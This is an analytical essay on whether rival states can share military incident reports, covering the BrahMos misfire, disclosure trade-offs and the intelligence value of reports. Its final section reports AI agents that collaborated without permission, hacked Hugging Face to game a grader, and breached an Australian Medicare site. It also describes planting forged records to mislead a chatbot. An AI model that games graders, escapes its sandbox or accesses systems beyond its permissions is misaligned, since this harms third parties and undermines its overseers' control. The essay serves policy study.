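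The physical cause came out two years later because one of the dismissed officers, Wing Commander Abhinav Sharma, went to court. India gave its own judges a more useful account of the accident than it had given the public in 2022. The air force told the Delhi High Court that the missile's combat connectors had "remained connected to the junction box". Samaa TV's *IAF admits this failure behind accidental BrahMos missile firing into Pakistan* quotes the air force as saying that the convoy's commander had failed to make sure the connectors were disconnected before the launcher moved. Editorji's *IAF reveals what led to accidental BrahMos missile firing towards Pakistan* (2024) reports that the inquiry heard 16 witnesses. The government also told the court that the launch could have led to a "warlike situation", in the words of The Wire's headline, *Misfired BrahMos Which Landed in Pakistan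 Could Have Led to Warlike Situation*.

Pakistan had wanted much more from the start. On 12 March it published seven questions, which Dawn's *Why did India fail to immediately inform about accidental missile launch* lists in full. Pakistan asked what type of missile it was, what path it had followed, whether it could destroy itself, and whether India kept missiles ready to fire during maintenance. It also asked whether the armed forces had really been in charge of the missile, or "some rogue elements". According to the Pakistani Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Indian official acceptance of “Accidental Firing” of Missile* (2022), Pakistan summoned India's senior diplomat in Islamabad to complain about "simplistic explanations" and demanded a joint inquiry.

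India kept its inquiry internal. Newsweek Pakistan (2022) reported that Pakistan rejected the "purported closure" of the case when India dismissed the officers, and The News, a Pakistani newspaper, later reported another request for a joint inquiry. India had an understandable reason to refuse, since an honest answer about how ready its missiles are during maintenance would have helped Pakistan plan for a war. But India could have explained the connectors in March 2022 or soon afterwards without revealing much about how the missile works, and this would have answered the question of how a missile can launch itself.

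### When reporting pays

A government deciding whether to disclose an accident can compare what it gains with what it gives away. In a simple model, it discloses when

p × C + L > R

Here p is the chance that the rival notices the event and misreads it, and C is the harm that misreading would do to the government that had the accident. L is the value of what that government learns from the rival in return. R is the harm it suffers from disclosure, including revealed secrets and embarrassment. The numbers below are invented, and only their relative sizes are meaningful.

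**Illustration: two accidents, with invented numbers**

| | Encounter incident: a drone crashes across the border | Internal near miss: targeting software mistakes a fishing boat for a warship, and an operator cancels the strike |
|---|---|---|
| p (chance the rival notices and misreads) | 0.6 | 0.01 |
| C (cost of the misreading) | 100 | 100 |
| L (value of what is learned in return) | 2 | 5 |
| R (cost of disclosure) | 15 | 20 |
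| p × C + L | 62 | 6 |
| Decision | Disclose | Stay silent |

The drone's owner should clearly report it, because silence would leave a 60% chance of a damaging misunderstanding. If the government reported the fishing boat incident, it would give up 20 to gain 6.

The government would disclose the near miss only if L rose above 19 or R fell below 6. An exchange could raise L if the rival sent equally useful reports in return, but the rival faces the same calculation and would also prefer to receive reports without sending any. Lowering R means leaving out sensitive details, which tends to lower L for the reader. This is the main reason to expect rival states to report encounters but keep near misses to themselves.

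In the model, the rival always believes the report. If the rival believes only some reports, the first term becomes b × p × C, where b is the chance of being believed. At b = 0.5 the drone's owner still gains 32 by reporting, more than the 15 it loses. At b = 0.2 it gains only 14, so silence becomes the better choice. A government that expects not to be believed has less reason to tell the truth, and its silence then gives the rival more reason to be suspicious.

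The model fits K-219 and the false alarm of 1983 well, but the BrahMos launch badly. A missile crash in a nuclear-armed neighbour's territory should be an easy case for disclosure, yet India waited two days. The poor fit may be partly because the model treats a government as one person. The officers who first knew about the launch had careers to protect, and the ministry may not have trusted what they told it. Officials also have to estimate p, and people who have just caused an accident may convince themselves that nobody noticed. Soviet officials may have done so in the two days after Chernobyl.

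The model also leaves out journalists. The near miss with the Chinese cargo ship became public within months. If the government in the illustration expected a 10% chance of a leak that would leave it worse off by 30, disclosing the fishing boat incident would be worth 3 more, or 9 in total. It would still stay silent, but governments in countries with a free press have somewhat more reason to disclose than others.

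### Deliberate acts described as malfunctions

Governments have also invented malfunctions. On 1 May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane deep inside its territory. The United States announced that a weather research aircraft had gone missing after its pilot reported trouble with his oxygen supply. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, then revealed that the Soviets had captured the pilot, Francis Gary Powers, alive and recovered parts of the aircraft. US officials had assumed that the pilot was dead and couldn't contradict them, and a drone would have no pilot to do so.

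A claim of malfunction can also be partly true. When a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in early 2023, China said it was a civilian airship, used mainly for weather research, that the wind had blown off course. American officials said it was built for spying, but later considered it possible that unusual winds had carried it away from its intended route. China may have lied about the balloon's purpose and told the truth about its path. An AI-guided drone on a secret mission could go astray in the same way, and its owner would then have to combine a true account of how it strayed with a false account of its mission.

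A government can pass off a deliberate drone flight as a malfunction because it would say the same thing if the drone had really failed. Suppose a country thinks there is a 20% chance that a drone crossed its border on purpose. If the owner would claim a malfunction either way, the chance stays at 20% after the claim. Evidence that is harder to fake does change it. Suppose the wreckage has a burnt-out navigation unit, which investigators would find after 90% of genuine failures but only 30% of deliberate flights (because the owner sometimes plants one). Out of 100 such crossings, 80 would be accidents, and 72 of those would leave a burnt-out unit. Of the 20 deliberate flights, 6 would. So 6 of the 78 crossings with a burnt-out unit would be deliberate, or about 8%.

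A government can also make its claim of an accident more credible by giving something up. If it has a faulty drone, it has reason to ground the others of the same type until engineers find the fault. A government using the drones to test its neighbour's defences would lose the use of them if it grounded them. The neighbour can watch whether the drones stop flying, at least near its own borders. Dismissing officers is weaker evidence, because a government can also dismiss people over a deliberate act.

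Even the dismissals and the court case did not settle the matter in Pakistan. The national security adviser, Moeed Yusuf, had asked in March 2022 whether the launch was inadvertent "or something more intentional". Atia Ali Kazmi, in a study for an Islamabad think tank, later ruled out an accident and judged that India had most likely targeted Pakistan deliberately. This seems unlikely, because a single unarmed missile that hits nothing important makes a poor attack. India could have been testing Pakistan's air defences, but that would have been an expensive and very dangerous way to do it. Still, India's changing story and its refusal of a joint inquiry gave sceptics some reason to doubt its account.

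A reputation for honesty might help. In the illustration, suppose that a rival believes only 20% of a government's reports, so the government would not bother to explain its crashed drone. Suppose also that reporting the near miss with the fishing boat, which it could have hidden, raises that figure to 60%. The government loses 14 by reporting the near miss. But explaining the drone now brings a benefit of 38 and a loss of 15, and the net gain of 23 outweighs the earlier loss. However, one honest report about a fishing boat would probably not raise belief that much, and a cynical rival might suspect that the government had sent it in order to be believed later.

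False notifications also have an immediate military use. If an air-defence crew has orders to hold fire while it checks a reported malfunction, an attacker could gain a few minutes by sending a false report before it strikes. Crews would soon learn to ignore such reports, and a government that honestly reported a failed drone would then lose the drone or suffer something worse.

### What a rival could check

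Radar can show where an object went and how fast, but less reliably than governments suggest. Pakistan said it detected the missile near the Indian city of Sirsa. Indian officials said it was launched from near Ambala, almost 175 kilometres away. The Federation of American Scientists considers India's account more likely because there is a known BrahMos base near Ambala and none near Sirsa.

The two sides also disagreed about why the missile had turned. Pakistani officials thought it had been heading for an Indian test range and then suddenly changed course. Indian defence sources said it had followed its wartime route, with safeguards to keep it away from any real target. A turn that looked like a fault to Pakistanis tracking the missile on radar may have been programmed. An autonomous drone's movements would be even harder to interpret, because it may choose its own route in flight.

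Wreckage can reveal what a weapon was and who built it. Within a day, Pakistan's military had concluded that the missile was supersonic, ground-launched and unarmed. Images of the weapon in Defence Blog's *Unexploded Indian drone missile found in Pakistan* were enough to identify its type and Indian manufacturer. But the debris at Mian Channu could not have shown that someone in India had left the connectors attached. Investigators might recover a drone's memory and learn what its software had detected, but they would still not know whether its commander had sent it there on purpose.

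Logs could fill some of that gap, but the owner keeps them and can alter them. The rival can compare them with its own recordings. If a log shows that the drone lost its command link at 14:02, the rival may have recorded the link still working at 14:10. A government that invents a log doesn't know exactly what the other side recorded, so each added detail increases its risk of being caught. Detailed reports are therefore more credible than vague ones, even before anyone checks them. However, explaining why it rejects a log might require the rival to reveal that it can intercept the link, so it may prefer to say only that it doesn't believe the story.

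A case from the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 shows how little anyone may be able to establish about an accident. Smoke appeared over Pakistan's Kirana Hills, which reports have linked to nuclear weapons storage. Indian Air Marshal A. K. Bharti told reporters that India had not hit the hills. In August 2026 General Anil Chauhan, India's top military officer during the fighting, said that India probably had hit them with a loitering munition, a drone that circles while it searches for a target and then dives into it. According to NDTV's *Low On Fuel, Indian Drone Inadvertently Hit Pak's Kirana Hills Nuke Facility*, Chauhan said India had sent many of them to look for radars around the nearby city of Sargodha. They can circle for about two hours, and one that finds no target comes down somewhere. "It must have come and hit one of those hills," he said.

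Chauhan inferred this 15 months later from how the weapon works. He said that Bharti had been right, because India had not targeted the hills, but Bharti had said that India had not hit them. Bharti may have believed that, since nobody had ordered a strike there. A government that does not know where all its weapons landed can give a false account of them without lying.

Pakistan, which had the best access to the site, did not confirm the accident either. Its foreign ministry rejected Chauhan's account and said that nothing sensitive had been damaged, according to The Week's *Did Indian loitering munition hit Kirana Hills* (2026). Pakistan has reasons to deny that an Indian weapon got through to such a place. Dawn reported in 2025 that Pakistan's military was collecting debris from Indian Harop drones, and the weapon at Kirana Hills was probably a Harop, according to NDTV. So Pakistan may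 well know what landed there, but a rival's evidence is useful as a check only if the rival is willing to publish it.

Even Indian officers drew different conclusions from the same event. Dhruv Katoch, a retired major general, accepted that India had not intended the strike but said it had hit the hills "very, very accurately", according to IANS's *Experts react to ex-CDS Chauhan's remarks on Kirana Hills incident* (2026). A weapon that runs out of time and falls on a hill leaves much the same crater as one aimed at it. Ved Malik, a former army chief, also called the strike inadvertent and warned that escalation could become harder to control, according to Business Today's *'Kirana Hills strike was inadvertent'* (2026). If Pakistan had believed in May 2025 that India was attacking its nuclear weapons, an explanation in August 2026 would have come far too late.

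To check a report of an internal near miss, the rival could only look for indirect signs that the reporting state believed it, such as a pause in flights, a sudden software update across the fleet or a change in how crews operate. A government that reported a serious fault but kept flying the same drones every day would be hard to believe.

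## What would a report reveal about how a force operates?

Detail makes an incident report easier to believe, but it also gives a foreign intelligence analyst more to work with. Suppose a navy that uses uncrewed patrol boats sent its rival this invented report:

> At 03:20 on 14 March, 60 kilometres off the coast, an uncrewed patrol boat classified a corvette (a small warship) from our own navy as a fishing vessel. The waves were about four metres high. An operator supervising six boats from shore noticed the error 11 minutes later when she compared the boat's camera picture with a coastal radar. Engineers found that they had trained the recognition software mostly on pictures of calm seas. They installed a correction on every boat by 2 April.

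Nobody was hurt, and the rival could not have known that anything had happened. Nearly every line of the report could help an engineer in another navy avoid the same mistake, but could also help the rival's analysts plan against the boats.

### What an analyst would infer

The time and position in one report show where a boat was on a particular night. Twenty such reports over a year would show which waters the navy patrols, how far from port its boats go and how often they operate at night.

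A rival may already know much of this. The Chinese companies that tracked American forces during the Iran war combine satellite images with the position signals that ships and aircraft broadcast, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chinese firms market Iran war intelligence ‘exposing’ U.S. forces* (2026). One of them, MizarVision, advertises that it "exposed" the refuelling patterns of American carrier groups. Another, Jing'an Technology, says it recorded more than 100,000 military-related movements in a few days around the start of February 2026. Some analysts suspect that the firms exaggerate, and point out that the American operation to capture Venezuela's president took Beijing by surprise. Even if a firm's products are poor, an official incident report would help it improve them, because it could check its estimates against a confirmed position. If its analysts had thought the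 boat was in harbour on 14 March and the report showed it was at sea, they would learn that their method can miss boats.

The account of the failure is more dangerous to the sender. The rival learns that the boats identify ships by camera and that high waves caused the software to misclassify a warship as harmless. If the rival wanted to get a small warship past the patrols, it would wait for bad weather. It might also try smoke, fog or a false outline, since software that fails on one kind of unfamiliar image may fail on others. The navy says it has corrected the fault, but the rival could easily test that by sailing a ship past a boat in a storm and watching how the boat responds.

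The way the operator noticed the error reveals something about the navy's sensors. The Earth's curve limits an ordinary radar's range, so the antenna must stand about 100 metres above the water to detect a ship 20 metres tall 60 kilometres away. The analyst can therefore search the coast for suitable hills. The rival has probably already found the radar from its transmissions, but it may not have known that the people supervising the boats can see the radar's picture.

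One operator was watching six boats, and the software had classified the corvette before she looked at it. A rival's analyst would conclude that the software classifies ships first and a person checks some of its classifications afterwards. A ship travelling at 20 knots covers almost seven kilometres during the 11-minute delay, which an attacker might try to lengthen by sending decoys towards several boats at once. The report doesn't reveal whether the boats carry weapons or whether the software may fire them without a person's approval, but it gives the rival a reason to find out.

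The repair took 19 days. If the rival found a different weakness, it could expect a few weeks to exploit it, although engineers would presumably work faster in a war. The repair went to every boat, which suggests that they all run the same software and share the same faults. If the navy had only told its operators to be more careful in bad weather, the rival would know that the fault was still there.

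A report can also reveal information by what it leaves out. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) warn in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that voluntary reports may allow "unintended inferences about undisclosed information". If a navy normally names the sensor that exposed an error but leaves it out of one report, a rival's analysts will suspect that the navy is hiding a sensor. A form with no line for the sensor reveals less than one on which officers sometimes leave that line blank.

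### Reading the cargo ship case the same way

CNN's sources described the near miss with the Chinese cargo ship in enough detail that it can be examined in the same way as the invented report. Suppose Washington had sent Beijing everything those sources later told CNN.

China already knew where its ship was. With the date, it could have searched its own records for American aircraft that took off and turned back. Its analysts would have had a confirmed example of how US forces prepare to board a ship, and could have watched for the same pattern. They would also have learned that a special operations command for the Pacific had been studying a Chinese ship in the Middle East.

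Revealing the sources of the data would have done the most damage. Beijing would have wanted to know who had handled the ship's manifest and whose communications the Americans could intercept. It could then have changed its codes or dismissed a suspected informant, and the United States would have lost the source. A report's readers can learn from the mistake without knowing the source.

The use of AI was already public knowledge. In January 2026 the Pentagon had announced a strategy for an "AI-first" force, which includes a project to turn intelligence into military capabilities faster. But the chatbot's use of public information suggests a way to deceive it. A rival could put false shipping records on a public website and hope that an American analyst's chatbot would find them. A thorough incident report would presumably identify the material that misled the chatbot, so a rival would know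 what kind to forge.

Officials examined the underlying intelligence only shortly before the planned boarding, so a false report could advance far into planning before anyone stopped it. A rival could also learn that there was no single standard for checking AI output, and would look for the organisation that checks least. A remedy could be much less sensitive. If the military had responded by requiring a label on every intelligence report written with AI, it could have told Beijing about the rule with almost no risk.

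Since 18 September 2026, Beijing has been able to read most of this in the press. An official account would now mainly confirm what was leaked, and the US could still leave out the intelligence source. The US would therefore give away less by sending a report than it would have before the leak, but it would also gain less from volunteering one.

### Six errors in 3,000 hours

An analyst can learn more from several reports together than from each one separately. In the following example all the numbers are invented.

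A navy might report that its five uncrewed patrol boats misidentified six ships over 100 days, but keep the number of patrol hours secret. A rival could still estimate the error rate from satellite images of the harbour. If images taken at various times of day show that a quarter of the boats are away on average, the boats spent about 3,000 hours on patrol (a quarter of 5 boats × 2,400 hours). Six errors in 3,000 hours is a rate of 2 per 1,000 hours.

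With a count as small as six, another 100 days might bring three errors or ten without any change in the software. If errors happen independently and at a steady rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare events. An observed count of six then gives a 95% interval of about 2.2 to 13.1 for the expected number. Over 3,000 hours, that is 0.7 to 4.4 errors per 1,000 hours, so the rival knows only roughly how reliable the boats are.

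The dates reveal more than the total. The rival compares them with weather records and finds that all six errors happened in rough seas, which made up only 500 of the 3,000 hours.

**Illustration: misidentifications by sea state, with invented numbers**

| | Patrol hours | Misidentifications | Rate per 1,000 hours | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rough sea | 500 | 6 | 12 | 4.4 to 26 |
| Calmer sea | 2,500 | 0 | 0 | 0 to 1.5 |
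| All patrols | 3,000 | 6 | 2 | 0.7 to 4.4 |

The intervals for rough and calmer seas do not overlap. If the weather made no difference, the chance that all six errors would fall in that sixth of the hours would be (1/6)⁶, or about 1 in 47,000. Even if the rival checked 20 different conditions before finding this pattern, luck would be a poor explanation for it, so the rival now has a good idea of when to act.

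The intervals understate the uncertainty because they account only for chance. A boat away from the harbour may be under repair elsewhere rather than at sea. The navy may also keep its boats in port during storms, in which case the rough hours are fewer than 500 and the rate is higher. The six errors are only the ones that somebody noticed. If operators check the software more often in bad weather because they trust it less, the pattern could partly reflect the extra checking.

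The rival also doesn't know how many warships the boats met, which matters more than patrol hours. Suppose a boat classifies four ships an hour. In 500 hours of rough sea the boats would classify 2,000 ships, and six errors would be 0.3% of the total, too low a rate for a rival captain to rely on. But if only 20 of those ships were warships, and the software mistook six of them for fishing vessels, it failed on 30% of the ships it most needed to recognise. The rival can't tell from the six reports whether the errors are a minor nuisance or a serious gap in the defences. A navy that publishes its errors therefore has good reason not to disclose how many warships its boats correctly identified.

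Calculations like these no longer require a large intelligence service. Schuler reports that the AI company Anthropic disrupted an Iran-linked user who had used its Claude models to build software for tracking American naval positions from public information. The material included ships' transponder identifiers and searches for commercial satellite images. A small state, or an armed group with a few capable programmers, could combine such data with any incident reports it obtained. A government that sends a report to one rival should assume that others may eventually read it.

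### Why arms control is rare

The boats' owner faces a problem that Coe and Vaynman identify in arms control. They argue that states often refuse to let inspectors look wherever they like because the inspectors would also see things that would help the other side in a war. Such access could remove the fear of secret cheating, which is the usual explanation for why states seldom limit their weapons even though both sides would save money by doing so.

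In their model, one state might secretly arm and the other monitors it. Let τ be the chance that the monitor detects secret arming in a given period. The state that might arm will keep to the deal only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds within one period, and k is what the attempt costs. S is the value the deal creates, which the monitor can use to reward compliance. G is how much better off the cheater would be with the new weapons than after being punished without them. The factor δ, a little below 1, makes future gains count for less than present ones. The left side is what the cheater expects to lose. The deal collapses if the arming succeeds, because the new weapons become visible, or if it fails and the monitor detects the attempt. The right side is what the cheater expects to gain, minus the cost of trying.

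With invented values of δ = 0.9, λ = 0.1, S = 2, G = 6 and k = 0.04, the monitor needs at least a 20% chance of detecting secret arming. If secret arming were twice as likely to succeed, the required chance would rise to 47%. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement.

There is also a maximum amount of monitoring, called the security requirement. The more the monitoring state sees, the better it would do in a war or an arms race, and beyond some point it would rather use what it has learned than keep the deal. A deal is possible only if the minimum lies below the maximum. Where weapons share a site with other secrets, the maximum is low, and there may be no acceptable level of monitoring.

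British cabinet papers from between the world wars provide some of the best evidence. The naval powers agreed to limit battleships, which took years to build and which spies could count in the shipyards. Limits on armies and air forces would have needed inspectors, and Britain objected, though it had no secret army to hide. The Admiralty feared inspectors would discover that stocks of war material had fallen to a "dangerously low level", and ministers worried that France would then stop believing Britain's promise to defend it. A government reporting failures in its air-defence software would likewise have to consider whether its allies would lose confidence in it, especially those that had bought the software.

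Iraq obstructed inspections in the 1990s partly to protect Saddam Hussein. Weapons work might have been hidden in his palaces, but he also slept there, and inspectors would have learned how his guards protected him while the United States was helping people who wanted to overthrow him. American officials mostly took his refusals as a sign that he was hiding weapons. If a government won't explain why its drone crossed a border because the explanation would expose a secret sensor, a rival could misread its silence in the same way.

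The theory fits incident reports well in one respect, because the details that make a report convincing and useful are often closely tied to secrets, as the radar was in the patrol-boat report. Reports of encounters are the exception, because the rival can already see most of what happened, just as spies could see a battleship in a shipyard.

Exchanging incident reports is less like arms control in the minimum each side must reveal. An arms control deal collapses if monitoring is too weak to deter cheating, but an exchange of reports limits no weapons and so has no limits to enforce. Even a short report with one useful lesson is worth having, so two governments could begin with very little detail and stop there. The sender also chooses what to disclose about each event, whereas an inspector walking through a factory may notice anything.

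Because the sender controls what a report says, a rival cannot rely on it. In Coe and Vaynman's model, monitoring sometimes misses secret arming but never produces a false alarm. An incident report could either conceal a real weakness or claim one that doesn't exist. The navy with the patrol boats might hide a serious fault, or it might report a weakness in rough seas that it had already repaired, then wait for the rival's ships to come out in a storm. A cautious rival would therefore want to confirm a weakness before risking ships on it, which makes honest reports somewhat less dangerous to send.

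Openness is also riskier for some governments than for others. Coe and Vaynman expect it to be less risky for a state with a free press, because outsiders already know a lot about it. The United States published its investigation of the USS Gettysburg shootings, so it would lose little by sending the same findings to Beijing. China publishes much less about its forces, so a report of similar length could reveal far more new information. Beijing might reasonably think that it would give away more than Washington in an exchange of equally detailed reports.

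Officials can also exaggerate the danger of disclosure. In the 1980s the Soviet military opposed inspections under the treaty that later eliminated land-based intermediate-range missiles. According to Coe and Vaynman, political leaders concluded that the military was mainly protecting its own waste and incompetence, and that inspections might embarrass it but would barely affect the balance of power. An officer who wants to suppress a report about a failed drone will probably cite national security too, and only somebody who knows the system well could tell whether the reason is genuine.

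### Improving the other side's weapons

A report can harm the sender even if it contains no secrets, because the rival may use it to build better weapons. After reading about the patrol boat, the rival's engineers might add pictures of rough seas to their own training data. Their boats would then make fewer dangerous mistakes near the sender's ships, but they would also be harder to evade in a war.

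Horowitz and Scharre do not decide in their CNAS paper whether an adversary's unsafe systems or its effective ones are the greater danger. They suggest that a state could reduce the risk of sharing its testing methods by describing how its testing bureaucracy works and withholding technical information. That approach suits advice about testing better than incident reports, because a report that omits the technical cause is of little use to an engineer.

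The balance depends heavily on how likely war is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fault in a rival's boats creates a 2% chance each year of an accidental clash that would do a government 100 units of harm. Helping the rival repair the fault would spare that government an expected 2 units a year. Suppose also that the chance of war is 1% a year, and that the repaired boats would do the government 50 more units of harm in a war. The repair then adds an expected 0.5 units of harm a year, so the government should help. If the chance of war rises to 5%, the added harm becomes 2.5 units a year, and the government would rather leave the fault alone. Two governments that expect a war soon will therefore share the least, although they may be the ones most likely to mistake an accident for an attack.

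These calculations assume that the rival would act on the report. The US Army was slow to respond to identification faults in its own Patriot system, which suggests that a report may often have little effect on a rival. That is disappointing if the purpose is learning, but it should reassure officials who worry about strengthening an enemy. Differences in design limit the effect further, because a correction to one navy's recognition software won't run on another navy's boats. The rival gets only the idea behind the correction.

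Governments have sometimes deliberately helped rivals with safety. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, which prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) explain in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that early versions were simple enough to describe without giving away sensitive information about the weapons. The links also do nothing to make a missile more accurate. Few lessons from AI failures would make a system safer with so little effect on its performance.

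Bucknall and colleagues list four risks of working with a rival on AI safety research. The work might advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, expose sensitive information about other technology, or give the rival an opportunity to do harm. Their list is also useful for thinking about military incident reports, though they did not assess them. A report about a failed patrol boat is unlikely to advance AI in general, but it might help the rival more than the sender, particularly if the sender is ahead and the rival is about to make the same mistake. The largest risk is exposing sensitive information, because of what an analyst could learn from the patrol-boat report. A rival could also do deliberate harm by sending a false report or attaching a data log that contains malicious code.

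The same paper considers common standards for AI incidents a comparatively easy area for cooperation. Such standards would define an incident and specify what information to share with whom. The paper argues that nobody needs to reveal a secret to agree on them, because they mostly write down what every side already knows. This is convincing for a blank reporting form, but a completed form is meant to tell the reader something new. Two rivals might therefore agree on a form fairly quickly and then submit no reports for years.

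RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) also treats incident reporting as safer than technical cooperation, which might help China advance its AI. This is true of reports limited to what happened and whether anyone intended it. But when a report explains a fault well enough for an engineer to repair it, there is little difference between incident reporting and technical cooperation.

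The risk is lower when the failure came from a commercial product. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) point out in *Dual Use Deception* that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses to some degree. If an army and thousands of businesses use the same chatbot, its maker has reason to repair a fault for all of them and may describe the repair publicly. If it does, the army gives away little by reporting the fault to a rival, though it would still want to hide what its analysts were using the chatbot for.

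### What a government could leave out

De-identification works in aviation but cannot hide the sender in an exchange between two states. Adding more states would help, but the details of a report could still identify its sender. Suppose ten states send reports to a common pool, and one report describes an uncrewed patrol boat in four-metre waves. If only three of the ten have such boats, and only one of those three patrols stormy waters, readers can tell which state sent the report.

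Removing names still protects people and units. The rival would learn that an American operator had made a mistake, but not which operator, base or contractor was involved. With those details, it could try to recruit the operator or break into the contractor's network. Officers may also report more honestly to their own government if they know the rival will not see their names.

Aggregation means reporting totals instead of single events. A yearly total would have hidden the dates of the six misidentifications, so the rival could not have connected them with the weather. It could still have calculated the overall rate by dividing the total by its estimate of patrol hours. A broad range, such as "between one and ten", would have made the rate harder to estimate too. A joint total does not hide either rival's number from the other, since each can subtract its own. If the total is 20 and one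 side contributed 12, it knows that the other had 8. Overlapping categories allow similar subtractions. A navy that reports 14 errors for all its uncrewed vessels and 8 for the submarines among them has also disclosed that its uncrewed surface boats had 6.

A rival learns almost nothing from totals. Knowing that another navy had six misidentifications does not help a reader prevent more of them. Totals could help show whether a problem is growing, but only if the rival believes that the sender counts its errors the same way every year.

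Delay works better, because software faults can be repaired. Once the navy has corrected its boats, the rival gains much less from knowing that they used to fail in rough seas. Software is easier to change than palaces or low ammunition stocks, so its owner has an advantage that Saddam Hussein and the Admiralty lacked. The waiting period should end when the fault is repaired rather than on a fixed date, since the Patriot's faults outlasted many deadlines a government might have chosen. Delay does less to protect information that the repair leaves unchanged, since a year later the radar will still be on its hill and one operator may still be supervising six boats.

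A late report cannot calm a crisis, so delay suits only reports meant for learning. Even those can arrive too late to prevent an accident. The United Airlines crew had their near miss on the approach to Dulles only six weeks before TWA Flight 514 crashed there. If two navies had bought the same commercial recognition software, one might have an accident while the other was still waiting to warn it of the danger.

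Governments could also share a cause without naming the particular boat, aircraft or computer system that failed. For the missile treaty, the United States similarly devised a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving a Soviet factory was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. Coe and Vaynman credit such narrower inspections with making the treaty acceptable. An incident report could likewise answer only a few agreed questions.

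After completing the repair, the patrol boat's navy might send this report: "Software that recognises ships from camera pictures mistook a warship for a fishing vessel in high waves, because engineers had trained it mostly on calm seas. An operator found the error by comparing the picture with data from another sensor." This version still gives engineers the most important lesson, without revealing where the boats patrol, where the radar is or how quickly the navy updates its software.

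The shorter version omits the fact that one operator was supervising six boats, which may be why she took 11 minutes to notice. That could be the lesson another navy most needs, but it is also what an attacker would most like to know. Similarly, the report is useless to an engineer unless it mentions the high waves, but the rival would then know which weather to try first in case the correction didn't work.

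Failures of office procedure are easier to share. Washington could have told Beijing that an analyst had used AI to write an intelligence report in the standard format, that readers did not realise this, and that a false claim about a ship had nearly led to a boarding. It could have done so without naming the command or the chatbot, or revealing the intercepted communications. China would have learned how such an error spreads. The United States would have benefited if the Chinese military had then started labelling its own AI-written reports, because the next false claim might be a Chinese one about an American ship.

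## What changes if a system was acting outside its operators' control?

The navy with the patrol boats could explain its failure because the software had only given a wrong answer, and an operator noticed. An AI agent, a system that carries out a task through many steps of its own choosing, can fail in another way. It may perform every step competently while pursuing an aim that nobody gave it. ("Aim" here means only the result its actions work towards.)

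An AI agent outside its operators' control can look for ways around obstacles and may continue for weeks. The missile that India accidentally fired into Pakistan in 2022 was also out of control, but it could not do this and came down within minutes. The agent's owner may find out late, or from the victim.

The best available evidence comes from two civilian cases in 2026, both involving OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT. These cases are relevant to armed forces because a military that built its agents on commercial models would be starting with models trained in similar ways.

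### Hugging Face, July 2026

In early July, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of AI agents a test called ExploitGym, in which each had to break into practice software and retrieve hidden data. The agents were supposed to work alone and offline. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let investigators from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, work on its premises for six days.

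Many of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. The agents soon found a way to produce the hidden data without solving the tasks. Their written reasoning shows that they expected the automatic grader to reject answers obtained that way, and METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. OpenAI's grader did not check how answers were obtained, so the attack gained them nothing.

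OpenAI missed several chances to notice what the agents were doing. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and agents going online without permission. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed a shared server. The security team's repairs accidentally erased the board, but the leaders handling the problem did not know it existed. By 8 July the agents had built another. They broke into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July and lost access on 13 July.

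Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to trace the break-in to its own agents, and it publicly accepted responsibility on 21 July.

Between rival states, those days could be very dangerous. Hugging Face's investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server, so a victim can hold evidence against a system's owner before the owner knows about the incident. If a rival's military found such evidence and complained, the owner's government might honestly deny involvement, then have to withdraw the denial a few days later, and the rival would probably remember the denial as a lie.

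### The Medicare portal, June 2026

On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It had already failed to get non-public data from another agency. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages that the government released to parliament to reconstruct what followed.

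OpenAI came across the breach while reviewing billions of past agent runs, and had documented it by 12 August. It did not email Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, until 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The email went to an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and staff found it about 36 hours later. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

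The email said that a model had read files on the server, but it described this as a "security vulnerability", and the agency first treated it as one. Staff spent several days confirming the flaw before the news reached senior politicians. Norway's 1995 warning about its research rocket also left out what the reader most needed to know. A government in OpenAI's position should begin by stating that its own system entered the other country's network without orders.

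Australian ministers objected more to the delay than to the damage. Richard Marles, the acting prime minister, called the delay utterly unacceptable but the impact "relatively minor", because the agent had obtained only aggregated statistics, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also complained that OpenAI had taken too long. Australia is a close American ally, and a rival such as China would have had more reason to ask what else had happened in those 83 days.

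The case also shows a gap in the definition of loss of control, which covers only systems that are still acting. When OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach, there was probably nothing left to stop, so a duty to notify that applied only while a system was outside its operators' control would not have covered the breach.

### Why a rival might value these reports more

OpenAI traced the July attack to causes that other developers may share. A navy that trained its software on too many pictures of calm seas, by contrast, has a fault specific to its own system. OpenAI had trained the model by reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for completing tasks. During one training run that contributed to the model, agents increasingly probed the computers around them and sent each other unauthorised messages. They also rarely gave up on tasks that appeared impossible. Any developer that rewards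 agents for persisting on hard problems, including one working for a rival army, could produce the same behaviour.

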